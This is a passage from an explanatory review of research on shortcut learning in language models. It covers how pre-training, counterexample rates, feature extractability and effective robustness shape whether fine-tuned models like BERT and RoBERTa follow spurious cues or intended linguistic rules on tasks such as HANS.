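Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base often chose the linguistic rule, and even it chose the surface rule much of the time. The choice depended heavily on the surface feature. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favored title case. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples to adopt the linguistic rule. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to do so reliably, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never did.

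Networks learned to detect the linguistic features from fairly little text but needed far more before they tended to use them. The evidence is cleanest between 10 million and 1 billion words, where the models were the same size and trained on the same sources, Wikipedia and self-published books. The models trained on 1 million words were smaller (45 million parameters instead of 125 million). RoBERTa-base had also trained on news and web pages, so the kind of text may explain part of its advantage.

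In a later comparison, the effect of more text looks less dependable. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report on a competition to pre-train models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. They reran six of the ambiguous tasks, including the one in the example above.

| Model | Average of six tasks | "-ing" main verb against "the" |
|---|---|---|
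| RoBERTa-base | −0.37 | −0.95 |
| Llama 2 | −0.24 | −0.77 |
| ELC-BERT (100 million words) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Contextualizer | 0.24 | −0.32 |

In 2020, RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic rule when the competing feature was the word "the". In the rerun, it did so on two of the three such tasks but followed the surface rule almost perfectly on the third. Omitting sentence length, the surface feature it was least likely to follow, from the six tasks probably lowered the average.

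Llama 2 has far more parameters than RoBERTa-base and was trained on much more text, but it did only slightly better. ELC-BERT, a version of BERT with a modified architecture, beat both after training on a small fraction of the text. Contextualizer, whose developers changed how they presented the training text, did better still. Within one kind of model, more text may strengthen the preference for linguistic rules, but it isn't guaranteed to, and other changes can matter more.

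### How easily a network can find a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a network learns a shortcut depends on the number of counterexamples and on how easily the network can extract each feature from its representations. The amount of pre-training text doesn't explain why a network learns one shortcut but not another.

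One of their tasks is to recognize whether "ever" is grammatical in a sentence. In "No student who was wrong ever resigned", it is, because "no" applies to the whole statement. In "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", it isn't, because "not" applies only inside the clause about the student. If every grammatical training sentence contains a negation and no ungrammatical one does, the network can learn the grammar or just look for "no" and "not". The second sentence is a shortcut-only example, because it has the shortcut feature (a negation) but not the intended one. The shortcut-only rate is the share of such examples in the training data:

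shortcut-only rate = number of shortcut-only examples / number of training examples.

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by description length. Suppose two people have the same sentences but only one of them knows the labels and has to send them to the other. Without any pattern, each yes-or-no label costs one bit. The sender can save bits by sending a first block of labels, after which both people train the same classifier on that block and use it to predict the next one. They repeat this with longer and longer blocks. Each label costs

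−log₂(probability that the classifier gave to the correct label),

so a label predicted with 50% confidence costs 1 bit and one predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.015 bits. The total is the minimum description length, or MDL. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. If s is the shortcut feature and t is the intended one, then

relative extractability of t = MDL(s) / MDL(t).

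A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut.

They first tried this on a small network without pre-training, using sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors at a shortcut-only rate of 0.1%. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept failing even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

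They then made 20 datasets of English sentences about three points of grammar: agreement between subject and verb, words such as "ever", and missing objects, as in "I know what you recognized". Each began with 2,000 training examples. They varied the shortcut-only rate from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which a fine-tuned model performed almost perfectly. The table gives the rank correlation between that rate and two measures of extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that the needed rate always falls as the measure rises.

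| Model | Relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL of the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even with no shortcut-only examples in training. This is the clearest case in these experiments of pre-trained networks choosing the right rule without counterexamples, and the ratio of the two features' extraction difficulty helps predict when it will happen. For RoBERTa, however, the difficulty of the shortcut alone predicts the result about as well as the ratio does. Some of its successes may therefore be due more to the shortcut being hard to extract than to a good grasp of grammar.

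Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest changing extractability directly, for example by first training a model on grammatical analysis, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. Their measurement is also similar to the outcome it predicts. To measure MDL, they trained all the network's weights, and for the intended feature they trained it to separate shortcut-only examples from examples with both features. A network that learns this distinction quickly will need few shortcut-only examples during fine-tuning.

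The English tests also contain no sentences with the intended feature alone, so a network that had learned to answer "yes" only when both features were present would get a perfect score.

Extractability also seems to matter when fine-tuning uses rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. GPT-2 needed a shortcut-only rate of 5% to do well on this task. With the most extractable intended features, it did well at every rate, including zero. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed on prompts with neither feature and tested only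 one shortcut at a time.

### Why predicting words might help

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, offers a mathematical reason why pre-training could make an intended feature easier to use. Let S be a shortcut word, C the rest of the sentence and Y the label. A network pre-trained to fill in blanks learns to estimate the probability of S given C, which Chiang calls Π. If the context C fully determines the label and the estimates are perfect, then

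I(Π; Y) ≥ I(S; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Π is therefore at least as informative about the label as the shortcut word. Chiang also proves that some learning method can use Π about as quickly as the word itself. The network thus has an easy feature that it computes from the context, where the reliable information is.

In a toy version with a shortcut that was right 96% of the time, a two-layer network without pre-training needed 1,953 updates on average to reach perfect accuracy. After pre-training to predict the shortcut from the context, it needed 857.

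The proof doesn't show that a real network will rely on Π, and Chiang points out that fine-tuned networks normally receive the complete sentence, not these probabilities. The proof also seems a poor explanation for RoBERTa's preferences in the 20 ambiguous tasks. In ordinary English, the form of the main verb is only weakly related to whether the sentence contains "the", so tracking the verb wouldn't help the network much in predicting "the" from its context.

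### Sentence types held back from training

HANS provides a test closer to the original problem. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI. They also trained each model five more times, each time leaving out a different six of the 30 templates. In these runs, the models still saw counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, but none from the six left-out templates. The table shows the average accuracy on the 15 templates for each label, before any pairs were added and when the template was left out of the added pairs.

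| Model | Non-entailment, MNLI only | Non-entailment, held back | Entailment, MNLI only | Entailment, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | 56 | 98 | 73 |
| ESIM | 1 | 35 | 99 | 71 |
| SPINN | 6 | 34 | 95 | 64 |

All three models became much better at rejecting false inferences from templates they had not trained on, but they also rejected more true ones. With the two labels weighted equally, BERT's accuracy on these templates rose from 55% to 64%, ESIM's rose from 50% to 53%, and SPINN's fell slightly. Only BERT clearly learned something that carried over to the new templates, which suggests that its pre-training helped, although its architecture also differs from the others.

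Some individual results were much better than the average. One training run left out all pairs that depend on an adverb at the start of the sentence. BERT still rejected 84% of inferences like "Probably the artists saw the authors" to "The artists saw the authors", and accepted 96% of those with adverbs like "certainly". ESIM rejected only 33% of the first kind. BERT failed to make the corresponding distinction with conditional words. It correctly rejected every inference from "Unless the senators ran, ..." to "The senators ran", but accepted only 3% of those from "Because the banker ran, ..." to "The banker ran". It had apparently learned to reject inferences to clauses in this position, whatever word introduced them.

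The additions also helped on a separate set of sentences that compare two things, which HANS lacks. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT still got all the entailments right.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) found in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that a few hundred added pairs can be enough, far fewer than 30,000. They took sentences from MNLI such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped the subject and object, and labelled the original and swapped sentences as a non-entailment pair. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each set. The table gives accuracy on the HANS non-entailments that test lexical overlap.

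| Sentence type | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |

All the added pairs were simple swaps, yet BERT improved on every other type. Min and colleagues had proposed that BERT failed earlier either because its representations lacked the necessary grammar, or because MNLI gave too little indication that inference depends on the grammar BERT already had. They argue that such broad improvement from so few examples supports the second explanation for most sentence types, but that the first may hold for passives. Randomly shuffled sentences with random labels didn't reliably help, so BERT needed examples that showed how word order matters.

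Part of the improvement again came from BERT predicting non-entailment more often. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on the lexical-overlap entailments fell from 96% to 77%. But accuracy on the non-entailments rose much more, from 28% to 73%, so BERT also became better at telling the two apart. It improved much less on the other two parts of HANS.

The 405 added pairs are not many compared with the several hundred full-overlap non-entailments already in MNLI. Their advantage may be that they all depend on word order, while a network can classify about half of McCoy and colleagues' 261 natural counterexamples correctly by looking for a negation. The number of counterexamples a network needs therefore depends on both its pre-training and how clearly the counterexamples rule out the shortcut.

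### From a few counterexamples to none

These results suggest that learning from rare examples and extrapolating without any may differ only in how many counterexamples a network needs before it adopts the intended rule. For RoBERTa models with 10 million words of pre-training, that number was between 30 and 100 in 10,000 examples. It fell to between 10 and 30 with 1 billion words, and for RoBERTa-base on some tasks it was zero. If pre-training keeps lowering the number, reaching zero doesn't need a separate explanation.

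Tu and colleagues' deletion experiment would then show that BERT and RoBERTa need some counterexamples to learn the intended rule from MNLI, but not that pre-training helps only when the training data contains counterexamples. Because of the same preference for grammatical rules, a model could need only a few counterexamples on a hard task and none on an easy one.

Even one counterexample proves that the shortcut has exceptions. Without any, the data give no reason to reject the shortcut, and the rule the network learns depends entirely on its existing biases. In practice, though, a network may well learn the shortcut anyway when only one example in 10,000 contradicts it, so the difference between one counterexample and none matters less in training than it does logically.

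The main objection is that the tasks where networks succeed with no counterexamples are much easier than natural language inference. The researchers generated the sentences from templates, and each rule concerns one feature of one sentence. Warstadt and colleagues note that inference requires combining grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world, and they expect networks to need more pre-training before they prefer such complex features.

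By McCoy and colleagues' count, about one in nine of MNLI's full-overlap pairs contradicts the shortcut, yet BERT still follows the shortcut on most HANS non-entailments after training on MNLI. In the ambiguous tasks, 1% counterexamples were enough for every amount of pre-training except the smallest. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of data differ in many ways, but it suggests that the inference rule is far harder to adopt. Knowing that a model needs no counterexamples for verb endings therefore tells us little about how many it would need for inference.

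The shortcuts are different too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary for it but not sufficient. The word "the" is irrelevant to whether the main verb ends in "-ing", so a network loses nothing by ignoring it. Negation often affects whether one sentence follows from another, but its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Word overlap is similar, since a network has to compare the words of the two sentences to judge an inference. A network can't ignore such features and has to learn how they combine with word order and grammar. The paper identifies rare or unseen combinations of this kind as the main difficulty.

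The intended features were also familiar from pre-training. RoBERTa's pre-training text contained billions of words in which main verbs, adjectives and subordinate clauses behave as they do in the tests, and it would have contained few sentences like "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The tense task applied new labels to a grammatical distinction already present in that text. These networks therefore extrapolated beyond their fine-tuning examples by using patterns that had probably appeared in pre-training. Only experiments that control the pre-training text can show how they would handle a pattern missing from both that text and the fine-tuning examples.

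## The opposite finding: pre-training helps with extrapolation, not with bias

Tu and colleagues concluded that pre-training helps a model learn from rare counterexamples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns missing from its fine-tuning data. Four years later, Cohen-Wang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that pre-training can help a model handle inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data but does little about misleading correlations within those data. Their evidence is a theorem about a very simple classifier and experiments with images. They ran no experiments on language, so applying their conclusion to HANS takes some interpretation.

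### What the starting weights can change

The theorem concerns logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Each input x is a list of numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights w to reduce the total error over the training examples,

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))).

Pre-training enters only through the starting weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that the training inputs don't vary in every direction, just as daytime photos don't vary between day and night. They also assume that the error has a minimum. Gradient descent, which lowers the error in repeated small steps, then ends at

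final weights = w* + (part of the starting weights orthogonal to all training inputs),

where w* depends only on the training data. The reason is that each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it can't move them in a direction at right angles to all those inputs. In the other directions the error has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any start.

Suppose every training input is (1, 0), and three have the label +1 and one has −1. The error is lowest when the classifier gives +1 a probability of 3/4:

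1 / (1 + e^(−w₁)) = 3/4, so w₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The single −1 label is needed for a minimum to exist, because with four +1 labels the first weight would grow forever. The second weight never changes because the second feature is always 0.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Probability of +1 for (1, 0) | Probability of +1 for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| (0, 2) | (1.10, 2) | 75% | 29% |

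The two classifiers agree on (1, 0), whatever their starting weights. On (1, −1), where the second feature has a value it never had in training, they give opposite answers. Which one is right depends on the task, so starting weights can help or hurt on new inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case of harm, in which a network pre-trained on ImageNet stayed very sensitive to tennis balls in photos after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

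If this carries over to large networks, pre-training can improve accuracy on out-of-support shifts but not on in-support ones. For example, if cats and dogs tend to be photographed in different settings, that correlation would mislead a pre-trained network as much as one trained from scratch.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

A pre-trained network usually does better on shifted data partly because it is better at the task in general. To isolate any extra benefit, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use effective robustness, a measure from earlier work on images. It is a model's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy expected of a model trained from scratch with the same in-distribution accuracy. They calculate it as follows.

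1. Train a range of models from scratch and measure each one's accuracy on in-distribution and shifted data.
2. Convert the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which usually brings the points closer to a straight line.
3. Fit a line with slope a and intercept b to the converted accuracies.
4. Subtract the line's prediction from the pre-trained model's accuracy on the shifted data:

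effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b).

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. The line predicts 63.4% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, and 78.3% for one with 90%. A pre-trained model that scores 90% in-distribution and 78.3% on the shifted data does almost 15 points better under the shift than a typical from-scratch model at 80%. Its effective robustness is still zero, because we would expect a from-scratch model that reached 90% to do just as well. If the pre-trained model instead scored 85% on the shifted data, its effective robustness would be 6.7 points.

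The measure only makes sense if the from-scratch models lie close to a line, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts for which they do.

### Tests on images

They first compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that others had pre-trained on different data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and had been trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photos, no pre-trained model had an effective robustness above 1.80%. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, some had high effective robustness.

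Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made four shifts of their own by altering ImageNet, so that they knew which were in-support.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint that goes with their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Near zero |
| Class frequency | 500 classes are rare and 500 common | The frequencies are reversed | In-support | Near zero |
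| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

These results fit the theorem well. The baseline was a single network trained from scratch and tested at different points in its training, but earlier work had found that this usually gives much the same line as testing many networks.

They also used their classifier for in-support images to split three natural test sets. They counted an image as out-of-support if the classifier estimated it to be less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the test set it came from.

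| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 |

On Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was much higher for the out-of-support images. Those images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. The gap shrank but remained large. The in-support result for sketches comes from only 162 images, about 0.3% of the set, so it is less certain than the one for the synthetic tints.

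ImageNet-V2 is an exception, since pre-training hardly helped even on the 8,080 images in its out-of-support part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photos are harder than ImageNet's but not really different in kind. That is plausible, but it means their method of sorting images does not reliably predict where pre-training will help.

If pre-training and methods for correcting bias fix different problems, combining them should fix both. In an experiment on satellite images, a model was trained on pictures from 2002–2012 and tested on pictures from 2016–2017. Pre-training improved accuracy in the region where the model did worst, and so did retraining the last layer with equal weight on each region. The two methods corrected mostly different images, and using both gave the highest accuracy there.

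### Sixty-four faces

The most practical experiment uses CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A network trained to recognize blond hair can use gender as a shortcut, and then does badly on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair color. A pre-trained network fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness.

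They then built a tiny dataset without the bias. They took photos of women and used image-editing software to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond, changing nothing else. They included both versions of each photo, so the two classes differed only in hair color. The same pre-trained network, fine-tuned on only 64 of these images, was accurate overall and much more robust than after fine-tuning on the full collection. Networks trained from scratch on such images also became more robust, but were much less accurate overall, even with many more images.

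The 64 images contain no men, so the pre-trained network had to extrapolate from women to men, and it did this better than networks trained from scratch. Balancing the number of blond and non-blond women without editing also worked, but less well.

Two details make the result less surprising. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and set it up to classify images using the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could do the task to some extent before it saw any of the 64 images. They also chose the training settings using many such small datasets, so finding good settings took more than 64 images.

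Still, the result supports the idea that a fairer version of Tu and colleagues' deletion would also remove MNLI's high-overlap entailments. The face dataset leaves out both blond and non-blond men, so its examples don't link gender with hair color.

### Learning from few examples, or extrapolating from them

The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the percentage of training images that had their class's tint. Pre-trained models' effective robustness stayed near zero at every setting except 90%, where it was higher. The researchers suggest that random tints are so rare at 90% that the shift is close to out-of-support, and that pre-training may help by "extrapolating better from the small number of randomly tinted examples".

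Tu and colleagues describe the same process but contrast it with extrapolation. The proportions are also similar. One in ten training images had a random tint, and by McCoy and colleagues' count, about one in nine of MNLI's full-overlap pairs contradicts the shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the earlier study's results this way in an appendix. They think pre-training helps to a limited extent in such cases but leaves the underlying bias in place.

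This explanation makes their rule harder to test. Their cats-and-dogs example of an in-support shift has the same 90% bias as the tint experiment in which pre-training did help. The cases differ in that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so any one pairing of class and tint is much rarer than an indoor dog. But if a shift can count as nearly out-of-support whenever pre-training helps, the rule no longer predicts much about rare counterexamples.

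The theorem doesn't answer the question either, because it describes the final weights if training runs long enough. Suppose the earlier example has 4,000 inputs of (1, 0), with three +1 labels for every −1, plus four inputs of (0, 1), two with each label. The training inputs now cover both directions, so both starting points lead to the same final weights, (1.10, 0). With the step size from the theorem's proof, the first weight comes within 0.01 of its final value in three steps. If the second weight starts at 2, it takes about 700 steps to fall far enough to change the answer for (1, −1). A classifier that starts at (0, 0) gives the final answer from the first step onward.

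Rare examples can therefore determine the final weights but still have little influence for a long time. The starting weights matter during that time, and researchers who fine-tune BERT for three epochs may well stop before it ends.

Large networks also break one of the theorem's assumptions. A model that classifies all its training examples correctly can usually lower its loss further by scaling up its weights, so the loss has no minimum. BERT got close to zero error on its training data, including the minority examples. Many settings of its weights would fit those data, and the starting weights can influence which one training finds.

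Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out this influence for a simple two-layer network in which each feature's effective weight is a product of weights from the two layers. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data exactly, training picks the one with the lowest penalty, and the penalty depends on pre-training. In one limiting case, it is

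penalty = Σ βᵢ² / |pᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the effective weight of feature i after pre-training and βᵢ its effective weight after fine-tuning. Features that were important in pre-training are therefore cheap to use again.

Suppose the only fine-tuning example has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit it. If pre-training gave both features the same weight, fine-tuning ends at the weights (0.5, 0.5). If pre-training gave the first feature nine times as much weight as the second, fine-tuning ends at (0.9, 0.1). If only the first feature matters, (0.9, 0.1) is closer to the correct weights, even though the fine-tuning example was the same.

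In this theory, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so pre-training can improve accuracy even without a distribution shift. Anguita and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how much the two tasks overlap and on the size of the network's initial weights, and that pre-training had no effect in some settings. They did not study shortcuts, but their result shows how a pre-trained network could learn more than others from the same few hundred minority examples. Logistic regression with a single best solution cannot show this effect.

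One conflict remains. Once Tu and colleagues had deleted enough minority examples, HANS should have become an out-of-support shift, where pre-training can help, but most of their models fell to about 50%. This doesn't refute the rule, which is only that pre-training can help with such shifts. The kind of extrapolation also differs, because networks that had never seen a tinted or upside-down image had no training examples pointing to the wrong answer, while all the high-overlap training pairs left in MNLI after the deletion pointed to it.

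### Measuring effective robustness on HANS

The findings may also differ because the two teams measured different things. Tu and colleagues compared raw accuracy, and their pre-trained models were also better on ordinary MNLI pairs. Most of the gain on HANS might disappear after subtracting what this general improvement predicts.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in measures can't explain the disagreement. Tu and colleagues list two models without BERT's kind of pre-training. One scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, and the other, ESIM, scored 78.1% and 49.1%. A line through these two points predicts about 48% on HANS for a model that does as well on MNLI as BERT-base or RoBERTa-large. BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS and RoBERTa-large 77.1%, so if this baseline is right, their effective robustness is about 14 and 29 points.

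But the baseline is very weak. It is a line through only two models, so we can't check whether the relation is linear, and the line has to extend well beyond the better of the two. The line is flat because a model that follows the overlap shortcut scores 50% on HANS however good it is at the rest of MNLI. Its score rises only once it learns exceptions to the shortcut. A from-scratch model that reached 85% on MNLI might have learned some exceptions too, so the line might not stay flat.

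*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that copies of BERT with similar MNLI accuracy scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS score, which agrees with Tu and colleagues' results. A single model's effective robustness on HANS would therefore depend heavily on the run. Averaging over many runs would help, but the from-scratch models would still be missing.

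Longer training had the opposite effect in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments. CLIP was more robust to the spurious tint when they fine-tuned it briefly or with a low learning rate, although its overall accuracy was lower. The results probably differ because CLIP started as a working classifier that ignored the link between tint and class, so it could learn the shortcut during fine-tuning. BERT started with a random output layer and had to learn the task from MNLI, where it seems to learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later.

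A better baseline for HANS might be accuracy on MNLI's minority examples. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps "by improving the i.i.d. [in-distribution] accuracy on minority groups". If so, the gain on HANS comes from better in-distribution accuracy on examples too rare to affect the MNLI score, and pre-trained models should do no better on HANS than from-scratch models with the same accuracy on those examples. Neither team reports the from-scratch scores needed to check this.

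*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* gives the comparison for two pre-trained models. The MNLI pairs in the table are held-out non-entailments in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise.

| Model | MNLI, high-overlap non-entailments | HANS, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.6 | 56.2 |

Both models do far better on MNLI's high-overlap pairs than on HANS, and the gap between the two models is about four times as large on HANS. The paper notes that HANS often requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". The 80% threshold may also explain part of the difference, since a single new word in the hypothesis often reveals the answer.

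If HANS does test unfamiliar constructions, it is partly an out-of-support shift, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule allows for the gains. Tu and colleagues' account also predicts gains, because MNLI contains minority examples. We therefore can't tell from better HANS scores which account is right.

PAWS fits the rule more easily. The questions in its Quora part resemble those in QQP, so the shift is closer to an in-support one, and pre-training brought no clear benefit there. But this result fits equally well with Tu and colleagues' explanation that the pattern is harder to learn.

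### Later evidence from language models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that more pre-training data or larger models can't overcome dataset bias. If the lexical-overlap part of HANS is an in-support test, results on it are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3-base, a later pre-trained model, scored 89.66% on MNLI and 98.48% on this part of HANS. Half the pairs are non-entailments, so the model must have classified at least about 97% of those correctly. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.13% on SNLI and 98.95% on the same part of HANS.

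These models had largely stopped following the overlap shortcut on these pairs, though their ordinary training data still favored it. The scores fit Tu and colleagues' account, since most of MNLI's minority examples are in this category, and also fit a version of the rule in which HANS counts as out-of-support. They don't fit the claim that pre-training does not reduce failures caused by biased data, unless DeBERTa's architecture or fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement.

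In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured effective robustness directly on language tasks. They fine-tuned models on training sets of different sizes and compared them at equal in-distribution accuracy. For natural language inference, they trained on MNLI or SNLI and tested on the other dataset, on medical notes and on HANS.

| Change to pre-training | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
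|---|---|---|---|
| More text (10 million to 1 billion words) | More robust | More robust | No clear change |
| Larger BERT models | Little change | More robust | Little change |

The table averages results over several test sets, so it can't show whether pre-training helped more with unfamiliar medical language than with the shortcut in HANS. Liu and colleagues also compared pre-trained models only with one another, not with models trained from scratch. Their results do show that a gain on one shift is little evidence of a gain on another. When they trained BERT models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on whole paragraphs, which requires extrapolation to longer text, the larger models had lower effective robustness.

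More recent language models remain vulnerable to biased fine-tuning data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with a spurious feature in either 10% or 90% of cases. They compared three methods, which used example answers, comparisons between pairs of answers, and single answers marked as good or bad. The models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger bias, and no method was best in every case. This agrees with the view that pre-training doesn't remove the effects of bias, but finding out whether it reduces them would take a comparison with models trained from scratch.

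*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is a more controlled test of the claim that pre-training helps with extrapolation. Yang and Park pre-trained small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data never included the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer their positions. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

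A typical model got 89% of new questions right when the cities came from one group. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% among 278 models that differed only in their random seeds, and 216 of them showed no clear sign of generalizing. Pre-training made extrapolation possible, but it usually wasn't enough. When Yang and Park gave a separate version of the model the true coordinates throughout training, its accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, so the models had mostly failed to form a good enough map of the cities.

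Fine-tuning also behaved differently than the theorem predicts. In logistic regression, it doesn't change the weights in directions that the training inputs don't cover, but in these networks it often reshaped the map that pre-training had formed. The models whose weights changed most tended to do worst on mixed questions. Fine-tuning can therefore erase useful knowledge from pre-training even when nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts it.

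Yang and Park also pre-trained models on data that never linked a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. In 30 fine-tuning runs from these models, accuracy on the mixed questions never rose above about 20%.

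## Patterns missing from fine-tuning but present in pre-training

Yang and Park wrote their models' pre-training text themselves, so they knew exactly what it contained. Nobody knows this for a model trained on much of the web. If such a model handles a pattern missing from its fine-tuning data, it may be drawing on examples from pre-training. To test this, researchers remove the pattern from the pre-training text, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. Each comparison requires pre-training a model from scratch, so most of these models are small. Tu and colleagues made much the same comparison one stage later, with MNLI.

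### Learning a question rule without examples

After fine-tuning, BERT used the correct rule for forming English questions, which moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, even though its fine-tuning examples also fitted a rule that moves the first auxiliary. In "The string quartet he is rehearsing was composed by Mozart", the correct rule moves "was", while the first-auxiliary rule moves "is" and gives "Is the string quartet he rehearsing was composed by Mozart?" But BERT's pre-training text probably included questions that only the correct rule explains. Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, estimated that large pre-trained models had been trained on about 100,000 sentences that contradict the first-auxiliary rule.

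Warstadt wrote a filter to delete such sentences. It deletes any sentence that has either a question mark or an auxiliary before its subject, and that also has a second auxiliary or an embedded clause. In a check on about 11,400 sentences, the filter caught 99% of the relevant ones, but only about half of the sentences it deleted were relevant. For example, it unnecessarily deleted "You think you're going to get it back?"

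The filter removed 1.7% of the written training text, and Warstadt replaced it with more text that had passed the filter. By a rough estimate, the share of sentences that contradict the first-auxiliary rule fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A corpus of 100 million words would still contain about 100 such sentences.

Warstadt pre-trained 48 RoBERTa models, half on filtered text and half on ordinary text. The corpora ranged from 1 million to 1 billion words and came either from Wikipedia and books or from film and television subtitles. The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to a correct question and an incorrect one, without any fine-tuning.

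Some of the incorrect questions can be recognized by two words that rarely occur together, such as "that playing" in "the students that playing outside". On the standard examples, which include this clue, every model beat chance, and filtering made little difference. Warstadt also wrote questions without the clue. Models trained on at least 100 million words were almost perfect on most of these when both rules gave the right question. When only the correct rule gave the right question, the models often did worse than a baseline that just counts sequences of up to five words. Warstadt suggests that the models combine several rules of thumb, including the first-auxiliary rule.

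In a later talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt concluded that removing the examples mattered slightly, and only for written text. Models could learn the correct rule from the remaining text, but "only in the best case". The small effect is weak evidence of extrapolation, because even models trained on ordinary text often failed on the harder questions, so removing the examples could not make their performance much worse. The best case is more informative, but Warstadt leaves open whether it can be reproduced and how much the examples that slipped through the filter contributed.

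### Direct and indirect evidence

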